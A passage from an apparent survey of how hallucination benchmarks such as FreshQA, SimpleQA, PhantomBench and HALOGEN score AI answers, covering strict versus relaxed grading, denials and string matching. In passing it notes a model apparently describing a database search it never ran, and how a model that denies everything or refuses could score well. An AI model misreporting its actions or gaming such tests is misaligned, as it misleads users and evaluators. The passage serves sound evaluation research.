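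The researchers give a similar explanation. They attribute the drop for ChatGPT and GPT-4 mainly to outdated answers and, in many cases, refusals. Refusals are a puzzling cause, because under the published rules a refusal fails both modes and so cannot widen the gap between them. GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, and its gap there was the smallest of the four. The researchers attribute PaLM's drop to stray tokens, such as end-of-turn markers, and to hallucination.

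*HalluLens* does not count an outdated answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the training data. A stray token makes no claim, so it is not a hallucination under any of the definitions above.

The gap also doesn't count false main answers, which most people would consider the worst hallucinations. T5 Large, a small model, had a gap of zero because it failed 99.2% of the questions in both modes. Flan-PaLM failed 76.4% of the questions even under Relaxed, including almost all of those with false premises, but its gap was only 0.2 points, and Vu and colleagues credit it with "minimal hallucination" thanks to its concise answers.

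Even as a measure of side errors, the gap between the Relaxed and Strict scores is hard to compare between models, because only responses with a correct main answer can add to it. GPT-4's gap was more than three times PaLM's when PaLM received only the question. But Strict rejected about the same share of the responses that passed Relaxed, 38% for GPT-4 and 41% for PaLM.

Comparing two versions of the same setup is safer. When the researchers gave GPT-4 search results and sample answers, the gap between its Relaxed and Strict accuracy shrank from 17.8 points to 2.2. They then lengthened the sample answers. GPT-4's accuracy stayed at 77.8% under Relaxed but fell from 75.6% to 73.0% under Strict, a loss of 13 responses. The longer samples apparently did not change how many main answers it got right, but they led to more errors elsewhere in the responses.

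### Why length lowers a strict score

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can get. Suppose a model gives the right main answer with probability $p$ and adds $k$ side claims, each of which is true with probability $q$. If the errors are independent of each other, the probability that the response passes strict scoring is

$$P(\text{pass}) = p\,q^k$$

Under relaxed scoring it is simply $p$, assuming that none of the side errors affects the main answer. For a model that gets 90% of its main answers and 97% of its side claims right, the pass rates are:

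| Side claims per response | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 66% |
| 20 | 90% | 49% |

A response can easily make ten side claims. One FreshQA response correctly named Max Verstappen as the latest Formula 1 champion, then went through his career year by year, making well over ten claims. It failed under Strict scoring because of several errors, including a European Formula Three title he never won.

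A more accurate model can therefore score lower than a less accurate one if it makes more side claims. A model that makes ten side claims per response and gets 99% of them right passes 81% of the time, while a model that makes one per response and is right 97% of the time passes 87% of the time.

In practice, errors are not independent. A model that confuses *Frankenstein* with another novel may get the year, the publisher and the plot wrong in the same response, so that several errors make only one response fail. At the extreme, if a response's ten side claims were either all true or all false, the pass rate would be 87% instead of 66%. The pass rates of real models probably fall between these two figures.

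### The case for strict scoring

The drop from 90% to 66% reflects real errors. In that example, about a third of the longer responses contain a false statement, and a reader cannot tell which ones.

Readers don't separate a response's main answer from its side claims. A student who asks who wrote *Frankenstein* and receives response C may well copy "1823" into an essay. Seeing the correct author may even make the wrong year more believable. Whether a claim is a side claim also depends on the question, since 1823 would be the main answer if the student had asked when the novel was first published.

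Some requests, such as one for a short biography, have no main answer. Every sentence in the biography matters about equally, and a false one can do serious harm, as it did when ChatGPT described a Norwegian man as a murderer. Relaxed scoring doesn't make much sense here, and OpenAI's Person Hallucinations Test scores biographies strictly.

One could instead report the share of all claims that are true, which does not fall just because a response is longer. But a model could raise this score by padding its responses with easy facts, such as that *Frankenstein* is a novel. The share of true claims and the share of responses with an error can also rank systems differently. *AURA* (2026) presents an AI agent designed to work out what users need but have not asked for, and compares it with a standard tool-using agent. The new agent scored 0.09 higher on precision, which measures the accuracy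 of its claims, though the difference was not statistically significant. But it also had a higher hallucination rate, with at least one contradicted claim in 66.7% of its responses.

These figures come from a stricter rescoring. The researchers had first used a softer method that also gave credit for completeness. Under the stricter scoring, the agent's lead over the standard agent shrank and what they had called a "social win" for its probing method disappeared, but the overall evidence for that method became stronger.

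### Two demands in one word

A test can be strict by requiring the right name, or by requiring every claim to be true. FreshQA's Strict mode requires both. Its Relaxed mode allows some false claims but still fails a response that does not name the author. The no-false-claim criterion, which TruthfulQA uses for its truth score, requires every claim to be true but can pass a response that does not name the author. A fourth criterion has neither requirement and fails a response only if its main answer is wrong.

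The table shows which of the eight responses about *Frankenstein* pass each criterion:

| | False side claims allowed | Every claim must be true |
|---|---|---|
| **Right name required** | FreshQA Relaxed: A, B, C, H | FreshQA Strict: A, B, H |
| **Right name not required** | No wrong main answer: A, B, C, E, G, H | No-false-claim criterion: A, B, E, G, H |

D and F fail in every cell because they credit the novel to Percy Shelley. C passes only in the left column because it gives the wrong year. E and G pass only in the bottom row because neither names the author. Some graders may feel that a true denial such as E should not fail alongside D.

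Three of the placements are debatable. B is Mary Shelley's complete birth name, so it arguably satisfies FreshQA's rule on names, but a grader who did not recognize it would fail it in the top row. FreshQA requires a confident answer, and H is not confident, though it makes the right answer obvious. G makes a doubtful claim about the model, but it passes because TruthfulQA accepts such replies and the claim isn't about the novel.

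With these placements, the same eight responses have a failure rate of 62.5% under FreshQA Strict, 50% under FreshQA Relaxed, 37.5% under the no-false-claim criterion and 25% if only a wrong main answer counts. FreshQA reports accuracy, so its failures are not necessarily hallucinations. Subtracting a FreshQA score from 100% and calling the result a hallucination rate would count E and G as hallucinations, even though neither contains a false statement about the book.

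### Strict and relaxed scoring today

Software for running FreshQA does not always include both modes. NVIDIA's *FreshQA Evaluator*, a tool for testing AI agents, implements only Relaxed, with a model grader. Its documentation states that hallucinations are allowed as long as the main answer is accurate. But the tool reports its result as "accuracy", and someone who sees only that number could easily assume that the responses contained no false claims. NVIDIA's sample setups are for research agents that search the web. If these agents write long responses, relaxed scoring will leave most of the text unchecked.

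Other tests also report two scores but use different criteria. *S-EMBER* (2026), which tests how well models recall details from first-person recordings, has an Overall Accuracy and a stricter Clean Accuracy. Overall Accuracy allows extra details that nobody has verified, but not ones that contradict the known facts. Response C would fail on Overall Accuracy if the reference answers included the year 1818 and pass if they did not. For Clean Accuracy, a model grader flags any detail that the reference answers do not explicitly support. *S-EMBER* describes the gap between the scores as a tendency to embellish with "fabricated evidence". As with reference faithfulness, though, some of the flagged details may be true but unsupported, in the sense that NIST used in 2000.

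*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) comes close to the fourth criterion, under which only a wrong main answer fails. The test has 827 questions in Arabic, and people labeled the responses of 17 models. If the main answer is acceptable but the response also contains an inaccuracy, the labelers mark it "no hallucination" and record the inaccuracy separately. They also mark "I don't know" as "no hallucination". The rules are even more lenient toward a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty, which counts as an error but not a hallucination.

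Response C would therefore not raise a model's main hallucination rate on this test. Alansari and Luqman report a separate rate for such partial hallucinations. The column is labeled as percentages, but its values, which range from 0.00 to 0.04, must be fractions, because even one response out of 827 would be 0.12%. If so, strict scoring would add about 4 percentage points to the 65.4% factual hallucination rate of Grok 4, the model with the most partial hallucinations, and about 3 points to Claude Opus's 33.0%.

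The difference is small partly because the prompt asked for brief answers without additional details. Claude Opus averaged 25 words per response and had more partial hallucinations than GPT-5, which averaged 8, and the researchers suggest that wordiness may be the reason. OpenAI's o3 averaged only 5 words and had almost no partial hallucinations, but it also had the fewest responses that could count as partial, since about 80% were already factual hallucinations. Among Grok 4's responses that passed the main test, at least one in ten contained a false side claim.

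## When a denial is a reasonable answer

Response E, "Percy Shelley did not write it", fails both FreshQA modes even though it is true. It would fully answer "Did Percy Shelley write *Frankenstein*?", but it is an evasive reply to "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?", though few people would call it made up. Other denials are false. "There is no such novel" is as much a factual error as naming Percy Shelley.

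### Five denials and a test for them

A denial is false exactly when the thing it denies is true, but it contradicts the gold answer only if the two cannot both be true. Valjakka and colleagues draw a similar distinction between contradicted and unsupported claims.

"Barack Obama does not have any children" is false and contradicts the gold answer, "Malia and Sasha". "Nobody recorded who wrote *Frankenstein*" is also false, because many records name the author. But it does not contradict the gold answer, "Mary Shelley", since she could have written the book without anyone recording it. A scorer that checks only for contradictions of the gold answer will detect the false denial about Obama but miss the one about *Frankenstein*.

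Here is how five kinds of denial fare under the name requirement, the no-false-claim criterion and SimpleQA's definitions of its three grades:

| What the response does | Example | Name requirement | No-false-claim criterion | SimpleQA's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a wrong candidate | "Percy Shelley did not write it" | fails | passes | not attempted |
| Rejects a false premise | "She never won one", when asked what year Mary Shelley won the Nobel Prize | no name to give | passes | correct, if the gold answer is the correction |
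| Rejects a true premise | "There is no novel called *Frankenstein*" | fails | fails | incorrect |
| Reports finding nothing | "I could not find out who wrote it" | fails | passes if the report is true | not attempted |
| Claims that no record exists | "Nobody recorded who wrote it" | fails | fails | not attempted |

Response F, "It was not Mary Shelley; her husband wrote it", rejects the right candidate and fails everywhere.

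A question with a false premise has no right name, so requiring one makes no sense. The test's builders have to store the correction as the gold answer and require the response to make it, as FreshQA does. SimpleQA's questions are meant to have a single answer, so a false premise should get in only by mistake. If one did, the gold answer would contain the same mistake, and the grader would mark a true correction incorrect.

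### How the two SimpleQA prompts sort denials

The instructions for SimpleQA's model grader include sample answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The original prompt by Wei and colleagues labels "Barack Obama does not have any children" as incorrect. The four samples labeled "not attempted" include "I don't know" and a request to clarify which Obama the user means. None of these four reports a failed search or claims that the information is missing, so the grader had to classify such answers from the definitions.

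In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for responses that the original grading prompt handled badly. They had the grader label each response ten times, then read the responses whose labels varied most. They ran the grader at a setting that makes a model's output unusually random, so the variation shows where the prompt was vague but doesn't measure how often the grader mislabels a response in an ordinary run. In two of their published examples, the grader's labels differed on whether a denial counted as an attempt.

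In one question, the model had to give the full name of the Colombian soccer player Juan Guzmán, born in 1988. The gold answer is Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo. The model replied that it "was unable to find" such a player in the major soccer databases it had access to, and suggested that he might have played at a lower level or under a slightly different name. A failed search is compatible with any full name, including the gold answer, so the response is not attempted under SimpleQA's definitions.

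The other question asked how many years Burt, a character in the television series *Severance*, worked in the Optics and Design department. The gold answer is 7. The model replied that the show "doesn't explicitly state the exact number of years" and that Burt had been there for a very long time. This reply makes a claim about the show rather than reporting a failed search, so it is false if the show does give the number. But Burt could have worked there for seven years without anyone on screen mentioning it, so the reply doesn't strictly contradict the gold answer.

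One could argue the opposite, because Burt is fictional. There may be no fact about his years of service beyond what the series contains, in which case "the show never gives a number" comes close to saying that no number is right. This argument does not apply to Guzmán, who has a full name whether or not a database lists it.

Haas and colleagues resolved this by adding examples to the prompt. "I cannot find any information about the number of Barack Obama's children" now counts as not attempted, as does a reply that "the provided text" gives no such information. "Barack Obama does not have any children" is still incorrect. A response therefore avoids the worst grade if it denies having the information rather than the fact itself.

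The revised prompt also includes an instruction to ignore corrections to the question as long as they do not contradict the gold answer. One response correctly named Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam for a period in 1949, then added that his term had lasted until 1950. The original grader wavered over this response. Under the new rule, the correction does not affect the grade, whether or not it is true.

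### When "it is not stated" is false

A reply can be graded "not attempted" even if what it says is false. The sample about "the provided text" is an example, since SimpleQA's questions come without a text. The Guzmán response may also be false. It describes consulting soccer databases, but Haas and colleagues designed their test for models without search tools. If the response came from a model run that way, the search was made up.

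A SimpleQA grader could catch one of these false denials, "nobody recorded this", without looking anything up. Every gold answer has a supporting web page, so the claim should be false for every question except the few with faulty answers. But the prompt has the grader check only whether a response contradicts the gold answer, and that answer doesn't include the fact that a source exists.

A report of a failed search is harder to check, since its truth depends on what the model did. When an AI agent uses search tools, a log can show what it did. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) introduces a test with 1,800 simulated agent responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contain a planted hallucination. In 200 of those, the response claims to have found nothing although a tool returned results, an error labeled "False Absence". Because the researchers planted the errors, the test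 does not measure how often real agents make them.

A response can also correctly deny that something exists while making other false claims. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about 62,411 invented terms and names, including festivals, elections and creative works. They made the names by recombining parts of real ones and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A model grader then judged whether each response abstained, and any response that didn't was counted as a hallucination.

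Jung and Gonen read 64 of the abstentions by hand. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of the 23 (17.2% of all 64) contained false information. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, the model Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented. It then claimed that a train derailment had delayed a Delta plane in Atlanta in 2017, which Jung and Gonen marked as a hallucination. This response would fail under strict scoring but counts as a success in PhantomBench's hallucination rate.

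PhantomBench also counts a response as an abstention if it assumes that the thing exists but says it has no associated date or place. Such a response might be true of a real festival, but it gives the user the false impression that an invented one exists.

### A man who is not widely known

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked every false statement in the responses. He is a software researcher who describes himself as not widely known. He used himself as the test subject because public sources can be wrong or incomplete, whereas he knows his own life.

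Martin Monperrus's ranking lists 33 models, 13 of which made no false statements about him. Grok 4 made at least nine, including awards he never won. Instead of a biography, qwen3-235b-a22b replied that there was no widely recognized figure by his name. Monperrus judged this correct, since he is not a public figure by most definitions of fame, but he called the lack of any biographical information "a different kind of failure".

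The reply that Martin Monperrus is not "widely recognized" fairly describes his fame, but "There is no such person as Martin Monperrus" would have been false. A scorer that classed both replies as refusals would not distinguish the fair reply from the false one.

The ranking omits qwen3-235b-a22b. It made no false statements, so it would have tied for first place, although a reader would have learned almost nothing from it. Some of the 13 models that share first place may also have been evasive. Monperrus lists six of them among the models that wrote in the first person, with phrases such as "I don't have", but he does not report how much information each one gave.

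### Questions that call for a denial

In some tests, a denial is the best answer to every question. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tasks, includes one that asks models to describe the famous meeting between two notable people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Watt died in 1819, 25 years before Nietzsche's birth. The task uses 1,500 such pairs, drawn from a list of 400 people.

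A model grader decided whether each response confirmed or denied the meeting. A response counted as a hallucination if it confirmed the meeting or failed to abstain, so both "I have no information about that" and an explanation of the dates would pass. Results varied widely among the models, which all dated from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 and three Llama models passed every time, while Mistral 7B described 68% of the meetings and Alpaca 7B described 87%. Ravichander and colleagues checked 100 of the grader's decisions and agreed with 83%, so small differences between models on this task mean little.

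Success on this task did not carry over to other false premises. In another of their tasks, the question asks for more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v". GPT-4 gave a list anyway 39% of the time, and Llama-2 70B, which had also rejected every meeting, did so 80% of the time.

*Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) defines such questions more generally. "How many eyes does the sun have?" has a false premise because it assumes that the sun has eyes, whereas "Does the sun have eyes?" leaves that open. This difference in wording can affect how models respond. In PhantomBench, six models treated an invented thing as real in 16.2% of responses when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant.

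People often ask questions with false premises without meaning to. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Annotators compared each question with the most popular reply and found a false premise in about a quarter of the questions. One user asked how power plants store current, and the reply explained that they don't. Yu and colleagues follow the linguist Kaplan (1978) in treating a denial of the false premise as the adequate answer.

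They also read 50 of these corrections closely. About two thirds contained a word or phrase that signaled the correction, and 70% of those signals were negations. The remaining corrections explained how things work and left the reader to infer that the question was mistaken. A scorer that requires an explicit "no" would mark those wrong.

Small models do badly on CREPE even when asked directly whether a question is sound. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models this way on 500 sound questions and 500 with false premises. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67, and the fifth scored 0.43 because it called nearly every question sound. CREPE's false premises are often subtle misunderstandings of science, which are probably harder to spot than a made-up name.

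### A model that denies everything

The main argument for the name requirement resembles the "No comment" problem on TruthfulQA. A model that replied "There is no such thing" to every question would get a perfect score on HALOGEN's prompts about meetings, on PhantomBench, and on the tests of invented names by Bang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues. None of these tests would show that the model also denied that *Frankenstein* exists.

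The no-false-claim criterion would catch that denial, since it is false, but it can't catch a model that gives only safe denials. "Napoleon did not write it" is true of nearly every book, so a model that gave this reply to every question about authorship would be useless but would almost never assert anything false.

Some researchers apply the name requirement for this kind of reason. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives refusals the same label as hallucinations because it aims to surface a correct answer when one exists. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) counts a response to a short-answer question as a hallucination if it does not contain the gold answer, so it would count Response E as one even though the response is true.

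That drawback is large for questions about obscure people. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 people and things. A response earned credit only if it contained a specific true fact that the model could not have guessed from the question. For gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, only 12% of responses did. Most of the others were the word "unknown", which the prompt had told models to use if they did not recognize the name. Li and Shi wanted to measure recognition, so they reasonably gave these replies no credit. But as on FreshQA, a failure is not necessarily a hallucination, and most of these failures were honest replies.

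Tests with three grades make it possible to compare the two approaches on the same responses. Haas and colleagues report how many questions each model attempted and how many it got right, and the difference is the share of wrong answers:

| Model on SimpleQA Verified | Did not give the right answer | Gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 62.6% |
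| Claude Opus 4 | 80.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 82.7% | 23.1% |

The middle column applies the name requirement to dates, numbers and places as well. Claude Opus 4 did worse than GPT-4o by that measure, but failed about a quarter as often if only wrong answers count. Claude's actual rate of false statements could be higher than 16.3%, because the not-attempted grade also covers false claims that a fact is missing or unrecorded. Haas and colleagues do not report how common those claims were.

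Besides requiring a name, a test can stop a model from denying everything by pairing real subjects with invented ones, or sound questions with false premises, and counting both kinds of error. A model that denied everything would then make no errors on the invented books but fail on all the real ones. FalseQA, introduced in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, has this structure. According to *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), half of FalseQA's 4,730 questions have false premises and the other half are answerable questions from the same templates.

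Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, show why a test should include both sound questions and questions with false premises. They compared methods for making models reject false premises, such as having a model look for one before it answers, and scored responses to both kinds of question from 1 to 5. A response to a sound question got the top score if it did not try to correct anything. In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false premises did worse on sound questions. Simply asking the question worked best for sound questions and especially badly for false premises.

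Wang and colleagues traced the problem to fact-checking. They gave models individual premises derived from Wikidata facts, and half of the premises were true. Without search results, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 277 of 300 false premises but also 78 of 300 true ones. On premises about cancer, it rejected 93 of 100 false ones and 78 of 116 true ones. Olmo 3 7B rejected all 100 false premises about cancer, but also 96 of the 116 true ones.

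How much this matters depends on how often people ask questions with false premises. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found false premises in about 13. Suppose a model with Gemini's error rates on the Wikidata facts checked one premise in each of 100 such questions. It would wrongly reject about 23 of the 87 true premises and miss one of the 13 false ones, making 24 errors. A model that accepted every premise would make 13. The checker makes fewer errors only if more than about 22% of questions have a false premise, as on CREPE. A test made up entirely of false premises would favor the checker however rare they are in real questions.

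Still, a model can improve on both kinds of question at once. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into requests that ranged from neutral questions to demands for an article defending the claim. They tested models with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted how often the responses agreed with true claims and disagreed with false ones:

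| Model | True claims, without → with reasoning | False claims, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 76.8% → 69.8% | 54.7% → 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4% → 82.8% | 71.6% → 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2% → 86.2% | 68.6% → 73.7% |

With reasoning, Qwen rejected more false claims but accepted fewer true ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both. A test with only false claims would have shown both models improving and missed Qwen's decline on true claims. Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when told to write an article with evidence.

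The choice of real subjects also affects a paired test. Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates on invented things correlated strongly with those on rare real things (0.78) but only weakly with those on common ones (0.31). A test that paired invented authors with famous ones such as Mary Shelley would therefore miss many cases where a model fails to recognize a real person. The invented names also have to be convincing. Human raters found PhantomBench's invented names as plausible as rare real ones but less specific, which might help a model tell the two apart.

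Pairing does not help score response E, which neither invents a book nor denies a real one. A scorer has to record separately whether a response answers the question and whether its denial is true. E would then count as a true statement that leaves the question unanswered, and "Nobody recorded who wrote it" as a false one.

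## Matching the right name in the text

Name matching only compares the characters in a response with those in the gold answer. It does not check whether the response answers the question or whether a denial is true, but it is a very common way to score short answers. In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) looked at 14 papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models, and 12 of them used exact match or word-overlap F1, two of the methods explained below.

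### How the programs compare text

The program first normalizes both texts so that trivial differences don't affect the match. The usual method comes from the scoring software for SQuAD, a 2016 reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages. It converts text to lower case and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Response A, "Mary Shelley.", becomes "mary shelley", and so does the gold answer.

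In exact match, the whole normalized response has to be identical to the gold answer. "Mary Shelley" passes and "It was Mary Shelley" fails.

Containment is a looser criterion that passes a response if the gold answer appears anywhere in it, so "It was Mary Shelley" passes too. Simple versions look for a run of letters instead of whole words, so a short name can match part of an unrelated word. If the gold answer to a question about "The Raven" is "Poe", the response "I don't know who wrote that poem" passes because "poem" starts with "poe".

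Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Suppose the response has $n_r$ words, the gold answer has $n_g$ words, and they share $m$ words. Precision is the shared part of the response, $P = m/n_r$, and recall is the shared part of the gold answer, $R = m/n_g$. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{n_r + n_g}$$

"Percy Shelley" shares one word with "Mary Shelley", and both have two words, so its F1 is 2/4, or 0.5. Researchers usually average F1 over all the questions, but they have to pick a cutoff to label a single response.

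All three methods can use a list of alternative names. The program compares the response with each name and keeps the best result. The test's builders can instead write a regular expression, a pattern that covers many variants. For example, `Mary (Wollstonecraft )?(Godwin|Shelley)` matches four forms of the author's name.

### The eight responses again

With "Mary Shelley" as the only gold answer, the three methods give these results:

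| Response | Exact match | Containment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Mary Shelley." | pass | pass | 1.00 |
| B: "Mary Wollstonecraft Godwin." | fail | fail | 0.40 |
| C: "Mary Shelley, who first published it in 1823." | fail | pass | 0.40 |
| D: "Percy Shelley." | fail | fail | 0.50 |
| E: "Percy Shelley did not write it." | fail | fail | 0.25 |
| F: "It was not Mary Shelley; her husband wrote it." | fail | pass | 0.36 |
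| G: "That is not something I have information about." | fail | fail | 0.00 |
| H: "I'm sorry, I can't be certain, but I believe it was Mary Shelley." | fail | pass | 0.27 |

Exact match passes only A. If a researcher treated every failure as a hallucination, the hallucination rate would be 87.5%.

Containment comes close to FreshQA's Relaxed mode, which passes A, B, C and H, but makes two errors by that standard. B is a false alarm because the program has no information that Mary Wollstonecraft Godwin and Mary Shelley are the same woman. F is a miss because the program matches the name without accounting for the "not" in front of it. The two errors cancel out, so both methods give a failure rate of 50%.

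E doesn't contain the author's name, so it correctly fails when the name is required. Under the no-false-claim criterion, containment gets five of the eight labels wrong. B, E and G are false alarms, and C and F are misses.

F1 is the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. D names the wrong person but has the second-highest score, since it is short and the surname matches. Any cutoff low enough to pass B, C or H would also pass D. Li and colleagues give an example of a plainly right answer with a low score, where "Joseph Biden" also gets 0.5 against the gold answer "Joe Biden". They argue that, by the rules of human quiz competitions, the words that have to match depend on the question. An answer about Joseph Robinette Biden must include "Biden", and "Robinette" alone is not enough.

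Adding B's name to the list would fix B, but no list can fix F. A careless list makes things worse. If it included "Shelley" by itself, containment would pass both D and E.

### Correct answers missing from the list

Researchers have known about false alarms like B since at least 2000. That year, Voorhees and Tice suggested scoring TREC contest answers with text patterns, but warned that a program cannot easily tell whether a difference in wording matters.

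One remedy is to collect more names for each answer. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, give the example of a model that was asked for Apple's chief executive and answered "Tim Cook", but was marked wrong because the gold answer was "Timothy Donald Cook". They added alternative names from Wikipedia and Freebase, a public database. On TriviaQA, this raised the average number of accepted answers per question from 1 to 14 and exact-match accuracy from 49.9% to 54.7%. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.7 on SQuAD. TriviaQA probably gained most because 93% of its answers are named people, places and things.

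Accuracy always rises when a test accepts more answers, so Si and colleagues read 50 newly accepted answers from each of the three tests and judged 145 of the 150 correct. The other five show how matching against a list of names can fail. In one, the model said that Rufus sang "Tell Me Something Good", but the gold answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and the researchers could not agree on whether to accept the shorter answer.

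Alternative names are riskier when a question asks for one particular name. Si and colleagues also used their lists to find extra training passages, and 16 of the 50 they checked for SQuAD were wrong. For a question about the nickname of Everton Football Club, the list included "Everton F. C." If all of Mary Shelley's names were interchangeable, "Mary Shelley" would count as a correct answer to a question about her name at birth.

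A second remedy is to have people decide which answers are equivalent. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected over 23,000 such judgments on SQuAD answers that had failed exact match. People judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. F1 did not reliably identify those pairs. "Napoleon" scored 0 against the gold answer "Napoleon's", while "P is not equal to NP" scored 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", a different mathematical claim.

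Bulian and colleagues also warn that F1 gives a false impression of degrees of correctness. An answer with an F1 of 0.6 is not twice as correct as one with 0.3, and they found many equivalent answers at every F1 level above zero. They trained a small language model on the human judgments, and its ratings matched the human ones on 89.7% of the test pairs, compared with 82.9% for F1 with the best cutoff from the training data.

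### When exact match met chatbots

Exact match is far less accurate when language models write their own sentences than when answers are a few words copied from a passage, as in SQuAD. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured this loss of accuracy on 301 questions from the open version of Natural Questions. Two of the researchers judged answers from 12 systems without knowing which system wrote each one, and they could search the web. They disagreed on 13.6% of the 1,490 distinct answers, and a third person settled those.

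Four of the systems show what happened:

| System | Exact match | People |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, with 64 sample answers | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |

InstructGPT was a forerunner of ChatGPT. DPR and EMDR² are older systems that search Wikipedia and return a short answer. Both versions of InstructGPT ranked at the bottom of the 12 systems when scored by exact match. When people judged the answers, the InstructGPT version given sample answers ranked first and DPR ranked last.

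The two InstructGPT rows show the same model with different prompts. The gap between them is 21.3 points under exact match but only 4.4 points under human judgment. Most of the apparent improvement must have come from the sample answers teaching the model to reply in a few words. A researcher who counted exact-match failures as hallucinations would have concluded that sample answers prevent a great many hallucinations.

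Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. About half (50.3%) meant the same as a gold answer but used different words. These included other forms of a name, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" (9.3% of the total), and full sentences with the gold answer inside them (10.1%), which containment would have accepted. Another 20.6% answered questions with several possible answers, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the gold answer, such as "1960" instead of "July 4, 1960". In about 14% of cases, the test was at fault because the question was ambiguous or the gold answer was wrong.

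So a longer list of names would have fixed only a modest part of the errors. It should help more on a test about people, where most gold answers are names.

Matching answers with regular expressions helped, but it still underestimated accuracy by an average of 9.9 percentage points on 444 questions from the TREC contests, for which people had written such patterns. It ranked the systems almost as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT.

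### Mostly false alarms

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, introduced EVOUNA, a set of human judgments for testing automatic scorers. It covers five systems on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The team used exact match for the one system that gives very short answers and containment for the four language models, because exact match would have failed nearly everything those models wrote.

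Across the ten combinations of system and test, people accepted 96% to 100% of the responses that matching passed. But matching failed 10% to 24% of the responses that people accepted. On Natural Questions, people judged 80.9% of GPT-4's answers correct, while containment passed only 65.8%.

Many of these errors have simple causes. Wang and colleagues give the examples of "Leonardo", which fails if the gold answer is "Leonardo da Vinci", and "September 8, 2010", which fails if the gold answer has the day first. Their example of a miss is an imagined response to a question about who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. The response mentions that Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald were friends, then names a book by Hemingway. The program passes the response because it contains Fitzgerald's name, even though it doesn't identify him as the author of *Gatsby*. On Natural Questions, such misleading mentions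 made up at most 6% of the errors they classified for any system.

However, the human judges' instructions made misses rarer than they would be under strict scoring. If a response gave a direct answer and then explained it, the judges had to ignore the explanation. They would have accepted response C despite its wrong year, as containment does. EVOUNA therefore shows that containment approximates relaxed scoring, but with too many false alarms.

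### Two checks of containment

Some hallucination researchers have adopted containment because it closely matched human judgments when they checked it. In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) each labeled the same 100 Falcon-40B responses to TriviaQA questions, and containment agreed with the majority label on 98.

The two failures were one false alarm and one miss:

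- A question asked which item belonging to the Amazon queen Hippolyte Hercules had to fetch. The gold answer was "Magical Girdle". The model replied "The girdle of Hippolyte", which is right but does not contain the word "magical".
- Another question asked which British prime minister was the first Earl of Stockton. The gold answers were "Harold Macmillan" and "Earl of Stockton". The model merely repeated the question, which contains "Earl of Stockton", so it passed.

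Falcon-40B got 67% of the full set of TriviaQA questions right under the containment rule. If the sample was similar, 98% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.95, which is excellent. With only 100 responses, though, true agreement could plausibly be as low as 93%. Snyder and colleagues also used the rule for five other models and for questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces, but did not report a check for these.

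*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, the 2026 study that would label response E a hallucination, includes a larger check that compared containment with human judgment on 750 responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in five languages. The questions asked for a place's capital, country or official language. On average, containment was right in over 95% of the English cases and over 88% of the others. Across the groups of 50 responses, one for each question type in each language, accuracy ranged from 78% for official languages in Bengali to 100% for official languages in English.

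The English errors were typically misses like the Earl of Stockton one. Asked for the capital of Houghton County, Michigan, the model wrongly named Hancock. The answer passed because the gold answer is "Houghton" and the response repeated the county's name. Ignoring any gold answer that already appears in the question would prevent this, but the correct response "Houghton" would then fail.

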